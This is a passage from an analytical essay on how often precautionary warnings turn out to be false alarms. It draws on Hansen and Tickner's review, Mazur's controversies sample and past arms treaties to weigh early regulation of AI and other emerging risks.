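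Page's comparison leaves out the option of deciding later. Waiting makes more sense if the harm would be reversible and late measures would still work. It also requires somebody to monitor the capability and have the authority to respond. The European Environment Agency studied past hazards and found that institutions for responding to early warnings were often lacking. Before June 2026, the United States had some monitoring of AI models but no settled rule for responding.

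### How often alarms are false

Fear of a false alarm is a good reason to wait only if false alarms are fairly common or very costly. The best-known attempt to count them is Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 review of early warnings about health and the environment. They searched the literature and interviewed experts in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, looking for cases that somebody had called needless regulation. They found 88, most of which came from a few works.

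They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if authorities had regulated the activity and there was later at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. The totals below come from their list of cases.

| Hansen and Tickner's judgement | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
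| Nobody regulated the activity | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were American cancer warnings on saccharin, limits on irradiated food, extra planting of maize in 1971 against a crop disease, and the 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu. The vaccination campaign shows that acting on a false alarm can still be defensible. Twelve soldiers at an army base had fallen ill with a virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one had died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country and set aside $135 million for vaccine. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent an equal loss, the spending was justified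 as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 3.5%. The epidemic never came, and the campaign itself led to some deaths, which this calculation leaves out.

One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer warning, a form of conditional commitment. Other officials thought distribution would then take too long. They had some reason to worry, because in the 1957 pandemic only about a quarter of the doses reached people before massive outbreaks began.

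The count of four is probably too low. It first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox replied in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that the paper's criteria classified many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. At least one entry supports this criticism, since the list counts monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe, as a real risk.

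The 32 uncertain cases do not show that caution was justified either. If all of them proved harmless and governments had regulated every one, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36. The search also missed at least one likely false alarm. NIH guidelines restricted gene splicing in 1976, and scientists later became confident that the feared danger was very small.

Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. They still conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers, but their method cannot establish this. They looked for false alarms among other people's complaints, while the agency's editors selected missed dangers as case studies, and nobody counted every example of either.

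The sociologist Allan Mazur had a better sample. He took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher had already listed, and judged them with decades of hindsight. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. That 42% false-alarm rate is much higher than four in 88, and it suggests that officials should expect many false warnings. It does not measure how often regulators are wrong, because Mazur counted warnings whether or not a government acted on them. Mazur also notes that regulators who respond to a false warning lose credibility they may need for the next danger.

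Valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions than from officials or campaigners. Scientists at such institutions gave the warning about mirror bacteria, but they also gave the mistaken one about gene splicing.

### What a few cases can show

A disaster that follows an ignored warning produces inquiries and books, while most fears that come to nothing are soon forgotten. Suppose governments ignore 100 warnings, of which 20 prove right. If historians write about 18 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 mistaken ones, 69% of the warnings they cover (18 of 26) will have come true, compared with 20% of all the ignored warnings.

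Successful early rules are easy to overlook. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there. A 1977 treaty banned large-scale manipulation of the weather and the environment as a weapon, which was mostly not yet possible. Governments do sometimes act first, then, but it is hard to know whether these treaties prevented anything, because the weapons might have proved useless anyway.

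The cases also differ in ways that limit how much one can show about another. Only a few governments could build atomic bombs in the 1940s and 1950s, and only a few companies now build the most capable AI models, but gene splicing soon spread to many laboratories. AI brings in billions of dollars, whereas nobody sells mirror bacteria. Inspectors can measure plutonium, but they may be unable to tell whether a drone waits for a person's approval. A company can turn a hosted model off and on again, but nobody can recall an escaped virus or a downloaded model. Armed forces already relied on automatic defences when the talks on autonomous weapons began, but hardly any soldiers depended on blinding lasers in 1995.

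Comparing cases within one institution removes some of these differences. Lasers and autonomous weapons came before the same treaty body under the same voting rule, so that rule alone cannot explain why governments banned only the lasers. But autonomous weapons are more useful to armies, violations of a ban would be harder to detect, more governments want to keep the weapons, and relations between the great powers are worse than when lasers were banned. With only two cases and at least four possible causes, nobody can tell how much each cause mattered.
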